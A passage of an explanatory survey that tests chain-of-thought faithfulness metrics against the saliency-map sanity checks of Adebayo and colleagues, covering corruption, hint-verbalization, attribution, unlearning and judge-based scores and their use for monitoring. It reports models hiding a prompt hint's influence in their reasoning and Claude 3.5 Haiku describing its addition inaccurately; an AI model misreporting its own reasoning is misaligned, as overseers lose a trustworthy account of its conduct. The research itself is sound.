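# Sanity checks from saliency research applied to chain-of-thought faithfulness metrics

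## Explanations, faithfulness and what it takes to test a metric

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Many people read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. To check whether it is, researchers have built faithfulness metrics, which take a model, a question, an answer and a CoT and return a score for how well the CoT reflects the process that produced the answer. Checking whether the metrics themselves work is harder.

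Researchers studying image classifiers ran into a version of this problem years earlier. They explained a classifier's output with saliency maps, which score each part of an input (usually each pixel) by how much it mattered to the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the classifier's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones and found that some popular kinds of map barely changed.

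### Saliency maps and chains of thought

The idea behind a saliency map is easiest to see in a linear classifier. If the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, then the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, matter most. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated it as roughly linear near a given image. They took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and used its size as that pixel's brightness in the map. A small change to a bright pixel therefore moves the score more than the same change to a dim one.

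Saliency maps often highlight the object in an image. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained without location labels. Their method missed in 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with such labels. Results like this encouraged people to read the maps as showing what a network relies on, and to hope that they would help with debugging or reveal a learned bias.

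*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. This CoT looks like a student's worked solution, and most readers will assume that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote.

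*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument for that assumption than resemblance. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written. A long enough serial calculation therefore has to pass through the CoT. On easier tasks the model doesn't need the CoT, so it may still write out its reasoning but doesn't have to include the important parts.

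Papers still commonly rely on CoTs. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 based on excerpts. They found 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, whose central claims depended on the CoT accurately describing the model's computation. The share is an estimate because of this classification method.

### Faithfulness and its neighbors

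Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, while plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of this distinction and also argues that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies and so loses something, which means a strict yes-or-no test would fail every explanation.

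Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful CoT. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the written reasoning and not on some other cause, and the CoT should include every critical cause, though not necessarily every internal operation. They add logical soundness but do not strictly require it, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The 2025 version of their paper still included procedural correctness in the definition itself.

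Whether a faithful explanation must be complete is also disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a CoT can be faithful without mentioning a hint (text in the prompt that points to a particular answer). So two people can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about what score a good metric should give its CoT.

**Plausibility.** Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. Part of the work went through something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60"). When the researchers asked the model how it had got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. The explanation is entirely convincing and leaves out much of what happened. (The model wrote it afterwards, so strictly it is not a CoT, but the gap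 is the same.)

Whether a CoT is correct does not determine whether it is faithful. Suppose that, in the triangle problem, the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 cm, but then adds 13 cm and answers 30. The answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it, so some unwritten computation corrected the error. Now suppose the model writes 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and answers 32. If it made an arithmetic mistake, the CoT is wrong but faithful. If it copied the false sum from a hint in the prompt without saying so, the identical text is unfaithful, at least for anyone who requires a faithful CoT to be complete.

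Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had experts label more than a thousand CoTs and found all four combinations in quantity:

| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, about 23% of the CoTs with right answers and 52% of those with wrong answers were unfaithful. Accuracy and faithfulness are less closely linked when faithfulness is scored from model behavior. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) found a weak and statistically insignificant association between them after controlling for model and task, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent association across datasets and models.

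**Monitorability** is whether a reader of the CoT, human or machine, can detect what the model did. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) require the reader to beat a simple baseline on fresh cases, so monitorability depends partly on the reader. According to Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the CoT must both contain the information and present it in a form the reader can use. A CoT in a language its reader does not know can fail only the second condition. Under the grading rules in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), it can earn full marks for containing all the needed reasoning and zero for legibility.

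Li and colleagues report the reverse case, detection without any assurance of faithfulness. They added false claims of expert endorsement to factual questions, and a monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases into swayed and unswayed. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule that used only the final answer did just as well. Seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed, so it is unknown whether those CoTs were faithful.

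### The model, the explanation and the metric

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) divides work on image classifiers into three levels: modeling, explaining and evaluating. A model f maps an input x to a prediction. An explanation method Φ takes the model, the input and the prediction and returns an explanation. A metric Ψ then turns the explanation into a number. Language models have the same three levels, with one difference at the explanation level.

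| Level | Saliency research | CoT research |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An image classifier | A language model |
| Explanation | A map that a separate method computes | Text that the model itself writes |
| Metric | For example, how far the class score falls when a tester erases the brightest pixels | For example, how often the answer changes when a tester alters the CoT |

Adebayo and colleagues tested the middle level by asking whether a method for making saliency maps gives a different map for a different model. No separate method produces a CoT, and a language model with random weights would write gibberish, so the text would change completely and the check would be trivial. For CoT, the score that a metric gives the text needs checking instead. This moves the saliency tests up one level, from the explanation to the metric that scores it.

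A low faithfulness score may mean that the CoT is unfaithful or that the metric is bad, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Hedström and colleagues found the same problem with images. In their illustration, the plain gradient map ranked best of three methods on one faithfulness metric and worst on another.

Neither field has a standard to check its metrics against, because nobody can read a network's reasoning directly off its weights and activations. If no one can verify an explanation, no one can verify a score for it either, a problem Hedström and colleagues call the Challenge of Unverifiability. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) concedes that nobody knows the "correct" map. For language models, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) relies on behavioral evidence instead, such as a model supporting contradictory answers with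 shifting arguments. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing metrics as proxies and does not try to show that they are valid.

Human labels are one possible standard for testing a metric, but they seem to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, at least when people assign them from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, so what they judge is its plausibility. Shen and colleagues' two annotators later reached high agreement after several rounds of discussion. This shows that they applied the same guidelines in the same way, but not that the guidelines track anything inside the model.

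The other option is to build cases in which the tester knows all or part of the truth because the tester put it there.

### What a validation can show

At a minimum, a metric's scores should depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues argue that an explanation can safely be rejected for a task if it stays the same under a change that matters for that task, and the same goes for a metric. Failures still need careful interpretation, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the checks' results depended on the image task. Passing proves much less, because a number computed by scrambling the model's weights together would respond to every change in them without measuring anything.

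Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a careful example of this grade of evidence in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They split a model's internal activity into features and identified those active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a CoT. Their score is the drop in the answer's probability when they remove these shared features. Removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the score depends on particular parts of the computation. This result doesn't establish whether a CoT with a higher score is more faithful.

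Testing whether a metric tracks faithfulness requires cases whose order of faithfulness is already known. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) ranks two models by verbalization, meaning how their CoTs mention the factors that influenced the answer, and tests whether several metrics can recover that order without seeing the labels. One metric, which measures how far a model's answers shift when the CoT is removed, separated the two models clearly but put them in the wrong order. It would have passed a check that only looked for a difference in scores between the models. The test also depends on verbalization being a good criterion for faithfulness, so anyone who thinks a CoT can be faithful without mentioning a hint has grounds to question the order itself.

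Users of a metric need evidence that it ranks naturally occurring cases correctly. Tests on planted faults may not provide this, because those faults may be cruder than the ones that arise in ordinary use, or may leave a mark in the text that a metric can detect instead of the fault itself. In natural cases, the correct ranking is unknown, so the evidence is indirect, such as agreement with human labels or with other metrics, and all of these can be wrong together.

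### AUROC and confounding

Many validations report their result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful CoT a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two unfaithful CoTs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give faithful CoTs the higher scores. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a user can't work out from a good AUROC where to set the threshold for flagging a CoT or how many false alarms to expect.

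It also doesn't show why the detector works. A confounder is a third factor that correlates with both the score and the property of interest, so the score looks informative when it is actually tracking the third factor. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decided.

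Something similar happens in real data. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used the human labels of FaithCoT-Bench to test a "detector" that uses only whether the answer is wrong and ignores the CoT. It reached an AUROC of 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric the paper tested, because 69% of the unfaithful CoTs in the release analyzed came with wrong answers. (The table above gives 52%.) The usual remedy is to hold the confounder fixed, here by comparing right answers only with right answers and wrong with wrong.

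A model's behavior can also confound a faithfulness metric. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write shorter CoTs. They measured faithfulness by how much a CoT helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. However, the change in score correlated much more strongly with the change in the models' consistency, or how often they repeat their own answer to the same question (0.87), than with the change in CoT length (0.46). An inconsistent model is hard to predict even when its CoT is good, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the CoTs became less faithful. Monitors reading the shortened CoTs could still mostly tell when something in the prompt had swayed the answer.

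## How chain-of-thought faithfulness metrics compute a score

Most faithfulness metrics test whether the model's answer changes when the tester alters the CoT, adds a hint to the prompt, or edits the model's weights. Other metrics change nothing and instead trace which words influenced the output or have a reader examine the CoT. All of these scores measure behavior, so interpreting them as measures of faithfulness requires a further assumption.

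### Corrupting the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four corruption metrics in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and many later papers reuse them. They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model write CoTs for multiple-choice questions, then asked for the final answer in a separate prompt, which lets a tester swap in an altered CoT before the model answers.

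In early answering, the tester asks the model for an answer after showing it none of its CoT, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the remaining sentences are presumably post-hoc, meaning they justify an answer the model had already reached. To compute a single score, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer matched the full-CoT answer against the share of the CoT shown, and took the area above the curve. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and easy grade-school science questions 0.02. The model had little need of a CoT for those science questions, since it got 96% of them right with or without one.

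To test the effect of adding mistakes, another model rewrites one sentence of the CoT so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so it evidently used the altered text. Had it still answered 7.2%, the result would have counted against the CoT's faithfulness, on the assumption that a model that keeps its answer is ignoring what it wrote. The error also has to be real, and Lanham and colleagues judged that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time.

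Paraphrasing addresses a different worry, that the model hides useful information in its choice of words. Another model rewords the opening sentences without seeing the question, and the original model carries on from there. If accuracy holds up, the exact wording probably wasn't carrying anything important. (They did not reword whole CoTs, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer.)

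The filler-token test replaces the CoT with a row of dots. A model does some computation for every token it reads, so a long CoT might help just by allowing more computation, regardless of its content. Lanham and colleagues therefore checked whether the dots raised accuracy above its level with no CoT. A rise would have meant that the model could do useful computation that the text didn't show.

Later papers use the filler test differently. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares the answer after filler with the answer after the full CoT, and treats the CoT as unfaithful if the two match. If a model gets a question right with its CoT, with filler dots, and with neither, the result is reassuring in the original test because the dots didn't help, but the later version counts the CoT as unfaithful.

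Step removal deletes selected sentences and leaves the rest. Shen and colleagues describe it as one case of a general scheme in which the tester changes a model's CoT *C* into *C′* and compares the original answer *a* with the new answer *a′*. If the answers differ, the altered steps had a causal effect, and if they don't, the CoT may be unfaithful. Their paraphrasing test may invert or distort the meaning of a step, whereas Lanham and colleagues' version preserves it. Two papers reporting a "paraphrasing" score may therefore have run nearly opposite tests.

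All these metrics also assume that the model handles the altered text normally. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a CoT cut off mid-sentence, or a long row of dots, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's answer could then change because the input is strange rather than because a needed step is missing.

### Binary and continuous scores

A corruption metric can produce a yes-or-no result or a number. Here, *p* is the probability of the model's original answer after the full CoT, and *p′* is the probability of the same answer after the corrupted CoT.

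- The binary score is 1 (faithful) if the model's top answer changes and 0 (unfaithful) if it stays the same.
- The continuous score is the drop in probability, *p* − *p′*.

For paraphrasing, a stable answer is the good result, so the scoring is reversed. The binary score is 1 if the answer stays the same, and Zaman and Srivastava define the continuous score as 1 − (*p* − *p′*). They keep the sign of the drop *p* − *p′* because a corruption that makes the model more confident in its answer is not evidence that the answer depended on the CoT.

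This example turns the earlier triangle problem into a multiple-choice question with the options 28, 30 and 32 cm. The model again finds the third side (13 cm), then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the model reads before answering | 28 cm | 30 cm | 32 cm | Drop for 30 cm | Binary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoT | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | | |
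| CoT without its last sentence | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Unfaithful |
| Dots | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Faithful |

Early answering and filler tokens give opposite results for the same CoT, but the model's behavior is consistent. Once it has read that the third side is 13 cm, it can easily add the three numbers without writing down the sum. With only dots, it also has to find the third side, and often fails. The early-answering result depended on where the CoT was cut, since a cut before the 13 cm might have changed the answer. Alternatively, the dots may simply have confused the model, in which case the "faithful" result means little.

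If the three options instead had probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 with the dots, the drop would still be 0.55, but 30 cm would be the top answer and the binary verdict would switch to unfaithful. The continuous score avoids such jumps. However, the drop can never exceed *p*, so the maximum score is lower for a CoT whose answer has a lower probability. Converting the score into a verdict also still requires a threshold.

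A model that ignores its CoT entirely will do badly on early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens, and perfectly on paraphrasing. This happens in practice. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran the binary tests on GPT-2, an old and weak model that barely reacts to edits. On one set of questions it scored 0% on the three metrics that reward a changed answer and 100% on paraphrasing. An average of the four would hide the one thing they had found out about it. (Necessity, Paraphrasability and Substantivity, which researchers have tried out on models with known faults, are continuous corruption metrics too.)

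### Checking whether the model mentions a hint

The verbalization rate leaves the CoT alone and changes the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the procedure in full:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed and the new answer is the one the hint pointed to.
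4. Check whether the CoT from the hinted run acknowledges the hint.

The rate is the number of acknowledged cases divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. A single CoT scores 1 if it mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Cases where the hint had no effect get no score. Young made 29,880 runs with written hints across twelve models and kept about a third of them (10,276) in step 3.

Step 3 is an inference that the hint caused the model to change its answer. If a model is about equally likely to choose either of two options, some other feature of the new prompt may shift its answer to the hinted one, and the metric still counts the case.

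Step 4 needs a judge, whose criterion affects the result. Young's pipeline first searched for telltale phrases and accepted any match. It sent the remaining CoTs to three language models, which decided whether the answer depended on the hint, a stricter requirement than mentioning it. When a single model applied the stricter criterion to all the same CoTs, the overall rate was 69.7% instead of 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* avoids keyword matching because a model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer.

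Calling a silent CoT unfaithful assumes that a faithful CoT mentions every factor that changed the answer. Some researchers reject this assumption, as the previous section described. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the model may not recognize the influence. For example, if the correct option is always A in a prompt's worked examples, the pattern can sway the model without being represented in any form the model could report. The model would still have failed to disclose the influence, but that is less worrying than hiding a known reason.

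### Tracing the influence of words

Parcalabescu and Frank's own metric, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It doesn't require an edited CoT or a judge.

The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the input tokens (words or parts of words) and the payoff is the probability of the output. To find token *j*'s share, take a subset *S* of the other tokens, hide the rest, and measure how much the probability rises when *j* joins:

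value(*S* with *j*) − value(*S*)

The Shapley value φ*ⱼ* is a weighted average of this difference over all possible subsets. The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample a small number of them. Even with sampling, one example takes about four minutes.

They next divide each φ*ⱼ* by the sum of all the absolute values, which puts the contributions on a common scale. Because an explanation has many tokens, they calculate the contributions to each one and average them. This gives two lists, one for the answer and one for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

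Suppose three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, CC-SHAP falls to 0.31, because the explanation depends mostly on a word that contributed little to the answer.

CC-SHAP is based on the assumption that a faithful explanation draws on the same parts of the input as the answer does. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency. The metric doesn't take into account what the explanation means, which is one reason for caution. If the professor's hint pushes a model both to answer C and to write an argument for C, the hint contributes heavily to both the answer and the argument. CC-SHAP would then be high even if the argument never mentions the professor.

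Similar use of the input also doesn't show that the shared part matters. Wang and colleagues compared overlap with causal effect for features inside the model instead of input words. When overlap was above the median, an above-median causal effect was only 8% more likely than its base rate.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* traces influence with less computation. It takes the derivative of the answer's loss (a measure of how improbable the answer is under the model) with respect to each token's internal vector, and uses the size of the derivative as that token's weight. One score is the CoT's share of the total weight, where higher is better. Another is the prompt's share, where a higher value suggests a shortcut from the question to the answer. This is essentially the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues with tokens in place of pixels. Such a metric depends on a saliency method, so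 any doubts about that method also apply to the metric.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

After a sentence such as "Paris is in France" is deleted from a CoT, the model can still supply that fact from its weights. For this reason, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, say that corruption metrics measure only contextual faithfulness, which is whether the answer follows the text in the model's context. They wanted to measure parametric faithfulness, which is whether the text matches the reasoning stored in the weights.

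One method has the model write a CoT and splits it into sentences. For each sentence, the method trains a separate copy of the model for five rounds to assign that sentence a lower probability. The copy then answers the question directly, without a CoT. If its answer differs from the original, the method counts the model as having relied on the information in that sentence.

The training minimizes a loss with two parts. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, which reuses the method, writes the part that does the forgetting as

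(2/β) · E[log(1 + (π(step) / π₀(step))^β)]

Here π₀(step) is the original model's probability of writing the step, π(step) is the copy's, and E is an average over the text to forget. The loss shrinks as the copy's probability falls below the original's, and the constant β sets the shape of the penalty. The other part penalizes the copy for behaving differently from the original on steps from other CoTs in the same dataset, so that it forgets only the targeted step. Training targets only content words and skips steps with too few of them.

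The training could change the answer by damaging the whole model, so Tutek and colleagues run three controls. They check how far the step's probability fell, whether answers to 20 other questions from the dataset stayed the same, and whether the copy still does as well on a general knowledge test. For Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, the step's probability fell by 71.5% on average and 96.4% of the other answers didn't change. They don't aim for a fall of 100%, because the step is an ordinary sentence and a model that could never produce it would probably lose its fluency.

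Like the corruption metrics, the method has a binary and a continuous score. Under the binary score, a CoT is faithful if unlearning any single step changes the answer. The continuous score for a step is the drop in the original answer's probability after unlearning that step, so comparing these scores shows which steps matter most.

Tutek and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the CoT may be unfaithful, the model may have had a second valid route to the answer, or the training may have missed where the model stored the information. A changed answer is stronger evidence, as long as the controls hold.

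*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes that the unlearning method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its CoT. Binary early answering with the whole CoT removed marks exactly these cases as unfaithful, so it rejects every CoT that the unlearning method finds faithful. The two metrics measure such different things that neither result is evidence against the other.

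### Leaving it to a reader

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone else predict the model's output. Zaman and Srivastava use a small language model as the simulator and compute

(simulator correct with the explanation) − (simulator correct without it)

"Correct" means matching the first model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Each term is 0 or 1, so the score for one example is 1, 0 or −1. If the simulator predicts the first model's answer from the question alone, even a good explanation can score at most 0.

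The assumption is that an explanation that makes a model predictable must contain its real reasons. But a CoT usually ends by stating the answer, which a simulator can copy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' variant, described earlier, makes copying harder by asking about related questions, so the explanation has to apply to a new case. A convincing rationalization may still support good predictions. For example, a reader who sees a long argument for C will predict C without learning about the professor's hint.

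A text-only judge rates the CoT directly, without a prediction step. Shen and colleagues prompt a language model to act as a "Faithfulness Auditor" and give it the question and the CoT. They tell it to look for explanations built around a predetermined answer and for unexplained jumps or reversals. They also caution that a CoT with a wrong calculation can still be faithful. The judge returns 0 for unfaithful, 1 for faithful or 2 for uncertain, with a short reason. Another kind of judge in their comparison goes through the CoT one step at a time.

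The judge has no access to the model that wrote the CoT, so the method works only if unfaithfulness leaves traces in the text. Shen and colleagues argue that it often does, and their human annotators worked from a list of such signs, including skipped steps and one-sided treatment of the options. But a model may also skip a step because it is obvious. And when an answer came from a hint, the CoT can still give a smooth, complete argument for it, with no gap for the judge to find.

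Some judges assess the quality of the reasoning in a CoT. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether language models can spot flaws planted in CoTs. It defines "faithfulness" as having valid steps that cover what they should, and distinguishes this from matching the model's internal computation. A judge could do very well on this task and still be unable to tell how the model reached its answer.

### Dependence and faithfulness

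Corruption metrics measure whether the answer depends on the text of the CoT. This dependence is different from faithfulness, and a CoT can have either one without the other.

A chain of thought can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it. In the triangle example, the deleted sentence may have described the calculation accurately, but it gets almost no credit under early answering because the model could redo the final sum without it. The answer may also be settled before the model writes anything, and the text may still explain accurately why it is right. Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful; they argue only that there are more ways for it to go wrong. In the adding-mistakes test, a model that catches the planted error, writes a correction and keeps its answer gets a binary score of 0, the same as a model that never used the text.

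Dependence is not sufficient for faithfulness either. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, and the model then chooses C because of that argument. If the argument is replaced with dots, the answer may well change, which gives a high filler-token score even though the CoT doesn't disclose that the argument came from the hint. Planted mistakes can also create dependence. Tutek and colleagues warn that a model may follow an error in its context instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

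*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured this kind of hidden influence. Its experiment took CoTs that a model had written under a hint without mentioning it and placed them after the original question, with the hint removed. It then compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability after the model's ordinary CoT:

indirect effect = average of [*p*(question, CoT written under the hint) − *p*(question, ordinary CoT)]

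Measuring the direct effect involves the reverse, adding the hint to the question while keeping the ordinary CoT. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the CoTs carried part of the hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. How much of the influence went through the CoT depended on the type of hint. The direct effect was generally larger when tags in the prompt gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the options.

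The paper takes this as evidence that CoTs that omit the hint are often incomplete rather than unfaithful, since they help produce the answer. That is a fair reply to the claim that such a CoT must be an afterthought. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know why the model chose C, because the CoT omits the professor's hint, which was a large part of the reason.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tries to cover the gap by requiring the CoT to be sufficient, complete, and necessary. A CoT is sufficient if it leaves a reader with little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the CoT provides. It is necessary if changing it changes the answer. According to the paper, these properties are logically independent. A CoT can be necessary and still omit information that affected the answer, so a high corruption score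 doesn't rule out such an omission.

A CoT can be complete in this sense without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. Completeness formally requires that the mutual information between prompt and answer, given the CoT, is close to zero. If a hint affected the answer only by biasing the argument in the CoT, this condition would hold, because the CoT would already contain everything the hint contributed. But the same CoT would score 0 for verbalization if it didn't mention the hint.

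## Randomization tests for saliency maps and what they prove

Each of these metrics returns a number whether or not its assumption holds. Saliency methods have a similar weakness, because they produce a map for any network, even one that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues relied on this weakness in two tests, one using networks with random weights and the other using networks trained on meaningless labels.

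### The two tests

The model parameter test keeps the image and the network's architecture fixed and replaces trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, the tester randomizes the layers in order, from the top layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, down toward the pixels. The tester makes a new map at each step until the whole network is random. In the independent version, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues took 17 steps to randomize Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet dataset into a thousand categories. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

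In the data test, the tester instead shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may have the label 7, and trains a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network has to memorize the images to do this, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method gives a test image the same map for this network as for the properly trained one, the map can't reflect what that network learned about how images relate to their labels.

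Both tests need a way to decide whether two maps are the same. Besides looking at them, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.
- Absolute rank correlation does the same after dropping the minus signs, so a pixel that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.
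- SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and is 1 for identical images.
- HOG similarity (from "histogram of oriented gradients") correlates the edge directions in the two maps.

To check that the four measures don't produce high values by chance, they compared random noise with gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs. All four values were within 0.002 of zero.

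### Which methods passed

| Method | How it makes a map | Result of the parameter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Signs changed, sizes stayed similar |
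| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradients on a path from a baseline image (usually black) to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Signs changed, sizes stayed similar |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map | Failed |

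The gradient and GradCAM maps changed sharply as soon as the top layer was random, while the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely changed. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a completely random one, so it wouldn't help anyone find out what the network had learned about bones.

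However, the published figures overstate the failures. A reviewer of the paper questioned the code for Guided Backpropagation, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug that kept the maps of both failing methods identical even when the early layers were random. Guided Backpropagation still failed in their own runs, but for a narrower reason. Its map stayed the same when they randomized the last layer and remained very similar when they also randomized some convolutional layers.

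The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose four pixels get the scores 4, −3, 2 and −1 from the trained network, and −4, −3, 2 and 1 from the randomized one. A map that shows only the size of each score looks the same for both networks, and the absolute rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the rank correlation is −0.2. Something like this happened with Inception v3. The structure of the photographed object remained visible in the maps after several steps of randomization, while the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. A viewer would think little had changed, although pixels that had counted for the class now often counted against it.

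### Edges without learning

Adebayo and colleagues explained the surviving structure by comparing saliency maps with edge detection, an image-processing technique that needs no model or training data. An edge detector's output on the same photographs closely resembled some of the saliency maps. This output often includes the main object's outline, which a viewer who already expects the object to matter can easily take as confirmation.

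They also worked through a very small network in which edges appear without any learning. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a gray image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of this total *l* with respect to the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

∂*l*/∂*xᵢⱼ* = Σ *aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ* · *wₖₘ*

Here *wₖₘ* are the nine filter weights, and *a* is 1 at positions where the filter gave a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, the neighboring values of *a* are all 1 or all 0, so the pixels there share the same derivative. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the derivative usually changes with it. This happens even if the weights are untrained. It is less certain that the same principle explains maps for deep networks, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest it only as a possibility.

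Methods that multiply by the input can preserve the image more directly. If you multiply a picture by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the results look alike because both contain the picture. For a linear model with weights *w*, the gradient map is *w*, which is white noise if the weights are random. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a map proportional to *w* times the image, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the image.

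One of the paper's reviewers doubted that edges in a saliency map were a sign of failure. A network with a single convolutional layer is little more than an edge detector, so a correct explanation of it might show edges. Another reviewer pointed out that ordinary networks process edges too. Resemblance to an edge detector's output is therefore weak evidence against a method. A map that stays the same when the network changes is stronger evidence.

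### From an unchanged map to a rejection

The case for discarding a method that fails has three steps:

1. An explanation can help someone debug a model, or find out what it learned from its data, only if the explanation depends on what the model learned.
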